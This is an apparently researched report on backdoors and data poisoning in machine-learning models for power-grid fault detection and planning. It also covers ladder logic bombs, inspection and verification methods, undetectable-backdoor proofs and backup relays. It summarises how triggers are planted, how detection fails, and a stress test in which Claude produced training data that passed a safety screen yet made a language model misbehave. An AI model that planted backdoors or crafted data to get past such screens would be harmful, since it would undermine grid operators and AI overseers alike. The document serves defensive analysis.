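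Neither experiment measured any of these consequences. Bai and colleagues suggest that their attack could increase misoperation and perhaps lead to cascading failures or blackouts, but they tested only the model's output and did not simulate how the grid would respond. The evidence is thinnest for false alarms. Some of their test cases represented normal operation, and the trigger presumably made the model report a fault in most of these, but they give no separate figure for them.

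### Backdoored forecasts

Other researchers have poisoned models used to plan a grid's operation rather than protect it. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) backdoors a model that forecasts the output of small generators such as solar panels. Utilities can use such forecasts to plan the next day, such as when to charge batteries. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model gives a false forecast chosen to make the plan worse.

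The simulations covered three planning tasks on four test networks with 13 to 123 buses, and the results are averages over 200 scenarios for each combination. The gap in the table is how much worse the plan was than the best possible one, in cost or whatever else the task was meant to minimise.

| Planning task | Gap with a clean model | Gap with a triggered backdoor | Voltages out of range, clean | Voltages out of range, triggered |
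| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling voltage | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Minimising operating cost | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric-vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In one case study, the false forecast overestimated solar power. The batteries did not charge enough beforehand, so the network bought electricity at peak prices and interrupted vehicle charging. Its transformer and capacitor settings did not change. When the researchers assumed that the network could not interrupt vehicle charging, their planning software found no workable solution.

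The harm from a sabotaged solar forecast builds up over hours, unlike that from a missed short circuit, and the network's relays can still clear any fault. The forecast is also easier to check, because each evening the utility can compare it with the solar power it received and record the difference, or residual. A large residual doesn't prove sabotage, since clouds cause forecast errors too, but it gives the utility a daily record of errors that a backdoored fault detector on a healthy line would not produce.

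Chen and colleagues also tested how easy the poisoned data was to detect. Two anomaly detectors, trained on clean data, scored 0.504 and 0.505 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Checks against simple physical facts caught some data from two older backdoor methods, such as solar output at night, but found almost nothing wrong with data from the new method.

### Poisoned grid optimisers

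A grid operator has to decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line. This calculation is called optimal power flow, and operators often repeat it every 15 minutes. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answer faster than conventional software can find it.

*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) poisoned three such models, using 200 simulated cases of a 200-bus grid. In two of the designs, the average cost error rose to well over 200%, from 11% in one and 2% in the other, and the plans broke the grid's physical limits by a wide margin. The third design, which forces every plan to stay within those limits, broke none of them after the poisoning, although its cost error rose from about 4% to 11%.

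These models had no trigger, so their errors were always present. Unlike a backdoor, the errors would show up on any day an engineer ran the conventional software on the same demand and compared the two plans.

The third design is encouraging for planning tools because it limits the damage even if nobody discovers the poisoning. It is hard to do the same for a fault detector. Software can reject a generation plan that is physically impossible, but "trip" and "do not trip" are both possible at any moment, so the limits of the grid alone do not show which one is wrong.

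### Tests on recorded data

The experiments published so far with recorded grid data cover other attacks or other tasks. In *Poisoning Attack against Event Classification in Distribution Synchrophasor Measurements*, Kamal, Shahsavari and Mohsenian-Rad used field measurements from precisely timed instruments on a distribution network. They poisoned a model that identifies the type of event on the network, but did not plant a backdoor. *Feature Collusion Attack on PMU Data Driven Event Classification* reports that poisoned training samples significantly lowered the accuracy of similar models on real data, even though the attacker did not know how the models worked. Acceptance tests are good at finding a general loss of accuracy, so neither result shows that a hidden trigger would survive real conditions.

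In the published work closest to an actual relay, Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) studied run-time attacks on learned models that detect false data reaching a line differential relay. The models had no backdoor, but small changes to the measurements from the far end of the line made them classify an attack as a real fault. The changes also made the relay trip falsely, as a backdoor could. The attack succeeded more than 99.7% of the time against some models. Training the models on examples of such attacks made them much more resistant.

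*A comparative analysis of different transmission line fault detectors and classifiers* (2024), another study of run-time attacks, found that models that were very accurate in normal conditions were more susceptible to false data. The false data reduced accuracy by up to 69% in models that detect faults and up to 28% in models that identify the fault type.

### The defences that researchers tried

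Jean and Kuniyilh left defences to future work, and Bai and colleagues report no test of one. Khan, Nabil and colleagues tested a defence on a related task in *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning based Power Quality Disturbances Classification*. Their models sort short recordings of a voltage waveform into 17 classes, such as normal, dips, surges and flicker. When they poisoned 20% of the training data, the attack succeeded at least 99.77% of the time in five types of model, and accuracy on clean data fell by less than one percentage point.

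Their defence measures how easily one small change, added to every input, alters the model's answers. A backdoor should make a model easier to push towards the wrong answer. They tested the defence with each of the 17 classes in turn as the attacker's target, and it flagged the poisoned model in 14 cases and missed it in three. In one of those three, the change altered none of the model's answers, so by this measure the poisoned model looked safer than a typical clean one.

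The 14 detections are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate. Khan and colleagues say that about 25% of a clean model's answers typically change, and they set their limit at 40%, but they don't report how many clean models would exceed it. Their "false positive rate" refers to poisoned models that the test passes as clean, which most researchers would call false negatives. A utility would want both error rates before rejecting a supplier's model.

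Other work defends against simpler kinds of poisoning. *A Multi-module Robust Method for Transient Stability Assessment against False Label Injection* (2024), for example, addresses false labels in the training data of a model that predicts whether a grid will stay stable after a disturbance. Such labels make the model worse in general, not only when a trigger is present.

### From simulation to a substation

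Real grid measurements are messier than the simulated ones in these experiments. *Robust Event Classification Using Imperfect Real-world PMU Data* describes the difficulty of training models on recordings from the western United States transmission grid, which contained noise, gaps and wrong timestamps. Two years of data from many instruments included only a few thousand labelled events. Bai and colleagues' simulated cases follow an earlier fault-location study, *Real-time Faulted Line Localization and PMU Placement in Power Systems* (2018), which tested its model with measurements of varying quality. Bai and colleagues do not report testing the backdoor this way.

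Noise might help the defender by blurring the trigger and lowering the attack success rate. It might also help the attacker by lowering the accuracy of clean models, which would make the small loss caused by a backdoor harder to notice. If something on the grid resembled the trigger, the detector would misbehave without the attacker's involvement, and engineers might discover the backdoor early. Nobody has published measurements showing which of these effects is largest for a fault detector.

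The experiments also rely on generous assumptions about the attacker's access. Bai and colleagues assume the attacker can alter the training measurements and their labels. Jean and Kuniyilh assume access to the data or the supply chain, and some involvement in training. Khan and colleagues describe an insider at the manufacturer or the utility who was present when the model was trained and could later enter an unattended substation.

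An attacker's access limits how much of the training data they can poison. Suppose a relay maker trains a detector on 99,000 simulated faults and 1,000 field records from its customers. A malicious customer who supplied only some of the field records could poison less than 1% of the total, while an employee who ran the simulations could easily poison 10%. The customer could still be a threat, because Bai and colleagues managed to plant the backdoor in both neural networks in a further test with only 1% of the data poisoned. How well the backdoor worked in that test depended on the trigger.

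*Defense against Joint Poison and Evasion Attacks* (2024) says that very few power system studies have considered poisoning together with attacks on live data. The backdoor experiments involve both, and the live readings that carry the trigger might fail a bad-data test.

Bai and colleagues accounted for this in theory by making the altered readings agree with one another according to the grid's equations, as the standard test requires. But they report no trial in which triggered readings went through a working test, with noisy meters and an attacker whose knowledge of the grid was incomplete. The readings could plausibly pass. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019), a study of run-time attacks, concludes that bad-data detectors may miss data crafted to fool a learned model. But an attacker working from an outdated map of the grid could also plausibly set off an alarm.

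None of the experiments with backdoored fault models included a working backup relay, so their attack success rates measure how often the model was wrong, not how often a fault stayed on the line. Suppose a poisoned detector misses 98 of 100 triggered short circuits, and an ordinary relay with its own measurements catches 95% of those. The relay would still clear about 93 of the 98 faults, though more slowly, and miss the other five. If the faults were branches leaning on a wire, the relay might catch none of them.

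## What inspecting a program or a model can find

An engineer can inspect a device for sabotage before it goes into service. For a controller, this means reading the program. Nobody can read a trained neural network this way, so the engineer can only test it, search it for odd behaviour, or examine its training data.

### Reading the program

Engineers write many controller programs in ladder logic, a graphical language that arranges rules like the rungs of a ladder. In *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems*, Govil, Agrawal and Tippenhauer (2017) introduced the term "ladder logic bomb" for malicious code, often with a trigger, written in this or a related controller language. They first tested the security of a common controller. It rejected an update to its built-in software when they replaced the manufacturer's digital certificate with their own, but it accepted a new control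 program without checking who had sent it.

They then wrote several logic bombs for SWaT, the Singapore water treatment plant. Each increased the program's memory use by only about 3% to 4%.

Govil and colleagues tested whether people could find such bombs by setting three challenges for six teams from universities and industry. They left one team out of the analysis because it reached its answer by an unrelated route. Of the other five, one found all three bombs, one found a single bomb and three found none. Some participants didn't know ladder logic well, which may have reduced the number found. But they all knew there was something to find, unlike an engineer doing a routine review. The researchers add that bombs are harder to find if a subcontractor wrote the program or nobody specified clearly what it should do.

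Software can do the first check. In *Static analysis for Ladder Logic Bombs (LLB) detection in Programmable Logic Controllers*, Miranda and Hayashi used 60 programs for filling a water tank, half of which contained bombs. Their software counted features such as comparisons, conditions and loops, and they trained classifiers on the counts. The best classifier scored 0.9692 on F1, a measure that combines the share of bombs found with the share of alarms that are correct. That is roughly the score for finding all 30 bombs with two false alarms.

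The length of the program text was one of the most useful features, possibly because a bomb adds text. A classifier that relies on it might do badly at a plant whose clean programs vary a lot in length. Miranda and Hayashi warn that their classifiers overfitted the small dataset and present the method as a way to choose which programs to inspect more closely.

### Proving that a bomb is absent

Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that a program can never do certain things. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) adapts an existing verifier to look for logic bombs. The verifier treats the controller's cycle as an endless loop in which the sensors may report any value at any time. The engineer supplies rules that must always hold, such as "these two valves are never open together". The verifier adds a rule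 that every cycle must finish within a set number of steps, because some bombs work by freezing the controller.

The verifier then attempts a proof by induction. It checks that the rules hold for the first few cycles, and that if they have held for that many cycles in a row, they must hold in the next one. If both checks succeed, the rules always hold. If a rule can be broken, the verifier returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it, which reveals the bomb's trigger without anyone having to guess it or wait for it to occur.

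Earlier verifiers discarded the contents of function blocks, which are reusable parts of a program, when they translated the program. In a public test set that Iacobelli and colleagues released in 2024, the bombs were inside these blocks, so the verifiers could not distinguish a sabotaged program from a clean one. Dantas and colleagues restored the missing contents with about 240 lines of code.

| Test set | Bombs found | Remarks |
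| --- | --- | --- |
| Iacobelli and colleagues' public set | 30 of 30 | It proved 29 of 30 clean programs safe and could not decide on the other |
| Programs generated for the study | 155 of 155 | No false alarms among 155 clean programs |
| One bomb written in five different ways | 5 of 5 | A simple pattern-matching check found only one |
| Programs modelled on SWaT, archived version | 149 of 150 | No false alarms among 150 clean programs |
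| Programs modelled on SWaT, later version | 73 of 150 | The software ran out of time on bombs with harder arithmetic |

In the last set, the verifier found all 50 bombs triggered by a timer but only 23 of the other 100. Dantas and colleagues concede that PLC-Defuser, a rival tool that examines the program's structure, does better on these other bombs. If the verifier runs out of time, the program may or may not contain a bomb. An engineer who assumed that programs were safe because the verifier found no bomb would have passed 77 sabotaged ones.

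A proof that a program contains no bomb covers only the rules someone wrote down, so it doesn't rule out a bomb that finishes every cycle on time and breaks none of those rules. For example, one of Govil and colleagues' bombs secretly recorded plant data, and it would pass unless the engineer had written a rule against that. The proof also assumes that the verifier is trustworthy and that the controller runs a single task in a simple repeating cycle.

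Verification also depends on a faithful translation. The verifier found 149 of the 150 with a setting that treats anything it cannot translate as if it could have any value. That setting also raised a false alarm on one of Iacobelli and colleagues' clean programs. A stricter setting leaves out parts that the verifier cannot translate faithfully, so its proofs do not cover those parts. With that setting, the verifier found only 75 of the 150.

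In principle, a verifier checking a rule that limits motor speed could have exposed Stuxnet's speed attack, but only if it had been given the program that was actually in the controller. An engineer who fetched the program through an infected computer would have got a clean copy, and the verifier would have proved that this copy obeyed the rule.

Proving that a neural network has no backdoor requires a formal prover that can handle the network and a rule for it to check. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure, notes that formal provers don't scale to models with billions of parameters, but fault detectors can be far smaller. Writing the rule is harder. "Never open both valves" takes one line, but "report a fault whenever there is one" requires a complete definition of a fault in terms of voltages and currents. An engineer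 who had that definition could build it into an ordinary relay and would not need the model.

### Comparing files

Govil and colleagues propose a central store that holds a trusted "golden" copy of every controller's program. A tool regularly fetches the program from each controller, compares it with the copy and shows any differences to an engineer. The engineer has to judge whether a difference is malicious, since routine maintenance changes programs too. The method assumes that no insider is involved, that nobody tampers with the network traffic and that the engineer's computer is clean, but Stuxnet infected engineers' computers.

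A utility can compare a learned fault detector with the supplier's copy in the same way, usually by checking its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. A match shows that the utility has the file the supplier released and that nobody swapped or altered it on the way to the substation.

A matching fingerprint does not rule out a backdoor trained in before delivery. Suppose a contractor poisons some fault records in March, the supplier trains the detector on them in April, and the utility checks the detector's fingerprint against the supplier's copy in June. Both copies contain the backdoor, so the fingerprints match. The supplier may be honest and unaware of the backdoor.

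A clean model can acquire a backdoor when software converts it into the form that runs on a device. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* warns that a compromised build system can silently restore a backdoor that someone has removed. It recommends reproducible builds, in which the same source always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can check the finished product by compiling the source themselves.

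### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a utility tries a detector on 3,000 test faults and it gets every one right. A detector that failed on 0.1% of faults would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999^3000), so the utility can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, *n* tests without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 3/*n*.

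This limit applies only to faults drawn from the same mix as the tests. If none of those faults contains the trigger, three million tests would be no better than 3,000 at finding it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan-approval model. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on typical customers, but random spot checks will miss wrong answers on inputs that rarely occur.

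If the trigger were a natural grid condition, the tests might include it by chance. If it accompanied one fault in 10,000, a random set of 3,000 faults would contain at least one triggered fault about 26% of the time. Even then, the engineers would probably see only one miss in 3,000 tests and might accept the detector.

If a relay sees about one fault a year, collecting 3,000 real faults for testing takes a combined 3,000 years of relay operation, so most tests will use simulated faults. If the supplier's simulator produced both the training data and the test data, the tests are not very independent of the model.

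The limit is even less useful for false alarms. Oelhaf and colleagues' detectors make a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds, so 3,000 consecutive decisions cover only 7.5 seconds. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average.

### Searching for the trigger

An inspector can also try to work out the trigger from the model itself, a method called trigger inversion. The inspector collects ordinary inputs, such as recordings of faults, and picks one of the model's possible answers, such as "no fault". A computer then searches for a single small change that pushes the model towards that answer when added to every recording. It starts with a random change and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in it, based on how each one affects the model's output. It does the same for every other answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the rest, the model may have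 a backdoor, and that change may resemble the trigger.

The defence that Khan and colleagues tried on power-quality models used a similar idea. The comparison is much less informative for a detector with only two answers, "fault" and "no fault", than for a fault locator with 87. Also, some changes should alter the answer. If the computer finds one that cancels most of the fault current in every recording, "no fault" is arguably correct.

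The usual search suits neural networks because it follows gradual changes in a model's output. The best detector in Oelhaf and colleagues' tests is made of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so an inspector would need a different kind of search.

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Researchers received trained models, some with backdoors ("trojans"), and built software to identify the backdoored ones. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. But it needs a lot of computing power.

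The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it on any inputs. It is fast and worked best on small models when the inspectors had a reference set of similar models. That might suit fault detectors, because many are small and a relay maker could train clean and poisoned examples for comparison. But the programme tested backdoors in models for tasks such as recognising images, processing text and detecting cyberattacks. Reese and colleagues found that methods for one kind of AI often failed on another without substantial changes, so somebody would have to test them on models that use grid measurements.

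The programme also found that models develop "natural trojans" without any attacker. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. Similarly, a fault detector could learn to associate faults with heavy load if the two happened to occur together in its training simulations. Inspection might then find something that behaves like a trigger without showing whether anyone planted it. The utility would have good reason to reject the detector in either case.

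Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to detect. Reese and colleagues ran detection software on language models whose backdoors worked less often than those in the main tests. On question-answering models, the typical drop in detection performance was small. In a later round, four detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to what guessing would achieve.

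### Looking for odd internal activity

Inspectors who have data containing the trigger can look at what the trigger does inside the network. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. The network had 121 inputs and about 10,500 weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Many units in such a network output zero for any given input, so only some connections, which the researchers call "active paths", carry a signal.

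For each record of traffic, they calculated how much every input contributed to the output by multiplying the input's value by a slope, which measures how strongly the output responds to that input. They grouped records with similar contributions and compared each group with the largest, which should represent normal behaviour. A person then examined the inputs that differed most.

The first experiment poisoned 1% of the data so that an unusual value of one input made the network treat malicious traffic as harmless. The grouping separated 3,233 triggered records from the rest and left only three in the main group. In the second experiment, the trigger involved two inputs, and 430 triggered records, about 12% of the total, ended up in the main group.

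The researchers then removed the backdoor by setting the weights that it mainly used to zero, without retraining the network.

| Trigger | Network | Malicious traffic recognised without the trigger | Malicious traffic recognised with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input | Before removal | 91.3% | 5.2% |
| One input | After removal | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two inputs | Before removal | 90.9% | 0% |
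| Two inputs | After removal | 90.9% | 90.5% |

These are good results, but Høyheim and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves and used one synthetic dataset. They also acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a shortcut the network learned without tampering, so an expert has to decide whether there is a good reason for the network to rely so heavily on one input. That may be harder for a fault detector that takes in thousands of related voltage and current samples, none of which means much alone.

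The method needs examples of the trigger. This is its main limitation for a utility, which has no examples if it receives only the finished detector. A supplier with the poisoned training data has them, though it may not know it.

Reese and colleagues are less optimistic about removing backdoors in general. They call removal an unsolved problem because the methods that TrojAI researchers tried could weaken a backdoor, but no one could be certain that the model was clean afterward.

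### Screening the training data

Whoever trains the detector can look for poisoned examples beforehand. The simplest check, rerunning some simulations to verify the labels, would catch Bai and colleagues' poisoning but not Jean and Kuniyilh's. Other checks look for unusual measurements or use the trained model itself. Spectral methods, for example, compare the network's internal responses to training examples that share a label and look for a small group that differs from the rest.

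No screen is certain to work. The anomaly detectors that Chen and colleagues tried on poisoned solar forecasts did no better than guessing. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a language model misbehave. In their stress test, the AI model Claude wrote the data and could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. Most of the successful data was fiction or role-play, which has no counterpart in fault records. The result is a reason not to rely on a single screen, but it does not show how well a screen would work on voltages and currents.

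Screening also requires access to the data. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from outside and see little or nothing of the training data. A utility buying a relay would usually have the same limited access unless its contract provided for an audit.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can train a model with an undetectable backdoor. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to slightly change any input so that the model gives the answer the supplier wants. The backdoor is undetectable in the sense that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from one that an honest supplier trained. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

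"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two versions of its result. The black-box version covers an inspector who can try inputs but cannot look inside the model. It works for any model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Without the backdoor's secret key, the inspector cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even if the inspector can query both. No feasible number of acceptance tests can therefore expose the backdoor.

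The white-box version is stronger because the inspector also gets the model's weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. This proof covers two kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about high-dimensional lattices, are too hard to solve efficiently.

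Later papers extend the result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives a white-box proof for standard network designs, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no test can detect, however much computing power it uses.

The theorem means that when a supplier controls the training, passing an inspection cannot prove that the model is clean. It does not show that most backdoors are undetectable. The ones in TrojAI's tests were clearly detectable, and inspection can still catch careless or unsophisticated attackers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could instead prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, including the choice of random numbers. That would not help against poisoned data, because running the procedure correctly on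 poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues think that spectral methods would probably reveal such a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned data. The training procedure has to learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

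Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's reconstructions classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, both did no better than guessing.

The proof is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting a backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Bai and colleagues' attacker poisoned about 130 cases. A utility investigating a missed fault might have only one recording, and nobody could be sure it contained a trigger. Kaneko also tested a defender who generated the examples by trigger inversion, which worked well for simple triggers, but most attempts failed for the most complicated ones. The proof does not cover Jean and Kuniyilh's backdoor, because that backdoor did not work through changed labels.

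### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. One option is to add random noise to every input to try to disrupt the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can work if the defender knows how large the trigger can be, but an attacker who knows what noise to expect can build a backdoor that withstands it. They also prove that signature-based backdoors can survive further training, so further training is not a reliable defense either.

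Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach. They compare it to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out, so the total should still be *x* + *y*, though the user never asked for that sum directly. All three calculations are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats the process with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

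The same approach can protect a model that is accurate on most inputs but has a backdoor on a few. The defender runs the model on random inputs related to the one in question and combines the outputs. An attacker may have prepared the original input but cannot predict the random ones. The defender does not need to see the model's weights or trust the supplier.

The defender has to know something about how the correct answers depend on the inputs. The proofs cover cases in which this relation is close to one of a few mathematical types, such as a weighted sum, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Without an assumption of this kind, the defender cannot reliably combine the answers.

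Nobody appears to have tried this on a fault detector, and it is unclear whether the assumption would hold. Combining a fault recording with random values could easily produce a waveform that no real grid would generate, and the model's output for it would be of little use. The method might apply if a shallow decision tree based on a few quantities described faults well, but engineers could then read and use the tree itself and would have little need for the model.

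## Backup protection and fault records as checks on a learned detector

If inspection cannot show that a learned fault detector is free of backdoors, a utility can compare its output with that of other protective devices on the same line. Transmission lines usually have several, because relays sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and an uncleared fault can destroy equipment. Each device detects faults independently, so its output can expose a backdoored detector's error even when the detector received accurate readings, but only after a fault has happened.

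### Several relays for one line

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid. Its standard PRC-004, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, describes an example line. Relays at both ends provide differential protection, distance protection, two kinds of overcurrent protection and several other functions. NERC calls the whole set a "composite protection system". If one function misses a short circuit, another may still trip the breaker.

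Relays that work on different principles tend to fail for different reasons. A distance relay can still clear most faults when differential protection loses the communication link it needs, and differential protection may detect a high-resistance fault that the distance relay measures incorrectly. Utilities can also buy their two main relays from different makers, so that one software error doesn't disable both.

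One relay often performs several protection functions, so a long list of functions can give a false impression of independence. In another of NERC's examples, a relay's differential function misses a fault, and the same relay's overcurrent function trips after a delay. The two functions use different principles but share a processor and the manufacturer's software. Even separate relays may share a battery or the wiring to the breaker's trip coil.

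Relays at neighbouring substations provide remote backup. They can detect faults beyond the far end of their own lines. They wait before tripping, commonly from about a third of a second to more than a second, to give the nearer relays time to act. NERC describes a case in which the protection of line A fails completely, so relays on lines B and C, which belong to two other companies, clear the fault. These relays are a very independent check because they have their own sensors and batteries. But their tripping also takes lines B and C out of service, and customers may lose power.

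Some checks don't rely on electrical measurements. If a fault inside a transformer draws very little current, the differential relay may not detect it. The fault still produces gas in the oil, and a sudden-pressure relay can sense the rise in pressure and disconnect the transformer.

### One fault and two answers

In this invented case, a 100-kilometre line has an ordinary distance relay and a learned detector. The detector's output is only advice to staff, so the detector cannot open the breaker or stop the relay from opening it.

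At 2:14 one morning, lightning causes a fault 30 kilometres from the substation. The current jumps to 2,000 amperes and the voltage falls to 24,000 volts. The relay calculates an impedance of 12 ohms, well inside its 32-ohm zone, and 20 milliseconds after the fault began it signals the breaker to open. The learned detector receives the same readings, estimates the probability of a fault at 0.03 and reports "normal". The breaker interrupts the current at 60 milliseconds. Half a second later it recloses, and the line returns to service.

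A fault recorder has saved the event. It samples the voltages and currents continuously and normally overwrites the samples after a short time, but when a reading crosses a set limit, it stores the samples from just before and after, along with the times of the relays' trip signals. In the morning, an engineer checks the relay's "target", an indicator that shows which function tripped. The target and the recording both indicate a genuine fault about 30 kilometres away.

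The engineers will notice the learned detector's mistake only if somebody logged its output. Even then, the detector may just have been slower than the relay. NERC notes that a working high-speed scheme may show no target because another function tripped first. Similarly, if a detector needs a full 20-millisecond cycle of fault data, its output after five milliseconds shouldn't count as a miss. In this case the detector had 60 milliseconds of data and still reported "normal", so the engineers treat it as a miss.

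They then use a test set to reproduce the recorded voltages and currents for the relay, and a computer to feed the same samples to a copy of the learned model.

| Relay on the rerun | Learned detector on the rerun | Likely explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips | Misses the fault again | A repeatable error in the model, from a backdoor, poor training data or a badly chosen threshold |
| Trips | Detects the fault | The installed detector received different data that night, or was running different software |
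| Does not trip | Either answer | The recording is incomplete, or someone has changed the relay's settings |

If the model detects the fault on the rerun, the engineers can't yet rule out a backdoor. An attacker may have altered the readings after the point where the recorder measures them, so the recording would contain the fault but not the trigger. A clock error or a loose connection could also explain why the detector missed the fault the first time. To tell these causes apart, the engineers need a log of the inputs that the detector itself received.

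If the model misses the fault again, the engineers can test a second model, trained on different data, on the same recording. If the second model detects the fault, the recording contained enough information to detect it, which makes the first model's training more suspect. The engineers can also change one recorded condition at a time, such as the load before the fault, and see when the first model's answer changes. They can repeat these tests thousands of times in an afternoon without waiting for another fault on the line, which might not happen for a year.

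### When a miss counts as a misoperation

PRC-004 requires the owner of a breaker to review each time a protection system opens it. The owner has 120 days to decide whether its equipment misoperated. Once it finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct the problem and to consider whether its other protection systems have the same problem. It can instead explain why it can't correct the problem or why doing so would not make the grid more reliable. It must carry out any plan it writes.

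The duty to consider other equipment could matter a lot for a learned detector, because a maker may install the same model in hundreds of relays. In an example from NERC, a relay misoperated because of a flaw in version 2 of its built-in software. The owner found 12 relays with that version across its grid and scheduled an update for all of them.

However, the learned detector's miss at 2:14 is not a misoperation under this rule. NERC judges the composite protection system, so one component's failure doesn't count if the system performed correctly. In one of NERC's examples, two independent high-speed schemes fail and slower overcurrent protection clears the fault without any other equipment tripping. NERC does not count that as a misoperation either.

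The definition makes sense for measuring reliability, since customers care whether a fault was cleared, not which relay cleared it. But when backup protection works well, a bad detector's failures don't appear in the statistics. A detector could miss ten faults in a year while its owner correctly recorded no misoperations. The owner would still have to review all ten breaker operations, so its engineers could discover the misses if they checked the detector's log.

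Other parts of the rule also limit what the reviews can find:

- A review starts when protection opens a breaker or when staff disconnect equipment by hand because protection failed. If no device detects a fault and nobody intervenes, there is no review.
- The rule applies to the bulk grid, broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. It therefore leaves out most distribution feeders, where faint faults are a major reason for wanting a learned detector.
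- A failure to reclose doesn't count. The small neural network that helps some relays decide when to reclose, one of the few such models in service, could wrongly keep a line open without causing a reportable misoperation.
- Owners need not separately identify repeated misoperations within 24 hours. Five failures during one storm could appear in the records as one.

An owner that can't explain a misoperation may declare that it found no cause and close the investigation. An earlier version of the standard required the owner to investigate at least once every two calendar quarters, but NERC has retired that requirement.

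### How often protection misoperates

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives both counts for its whole area, so the rates can be calculated from them.

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
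| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC published a newer edition, covering 2025, in June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). In Texas, the misoperation rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). In the western region, it was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025 (53 misoperations in 1,223 operations), according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, projected that the Midwestern rate would stay close to its 2024 level of nearly 6%.

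Engineers cannot use the 5.6% misoperation rate to work out how often an individual relay misses a fault, which is the figure they would want to compare with a learned detector's. Misoperations include trips with no fault on the protected equipment, and *NERC MISOPS*, an older Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of NERC's data, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. The rate also leaves out misses that backup protection covered well enough.

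Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes of misoperations across NERC's area. In the western region, incorrect settings accounted for 41% of misoperations in 2024 and relay failures for 14%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). An incorrect setting is the closest innocent equivalent of a backdoor because it can sit in a relay for years without effect until a particular kind of fault exposes it. An engineer who finds that a detector missed a fault therefore has good reason to suspect an ordinary mistake first.

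Texas RE lists the cause of 17% of its region's 2025 misoperations as unknown, and says this category grew significantly from 2024. Nothing in its report points to sabotage. But if a backdoor caused a misoperation and investigators didn't find it, they might well list the cause as unknown.

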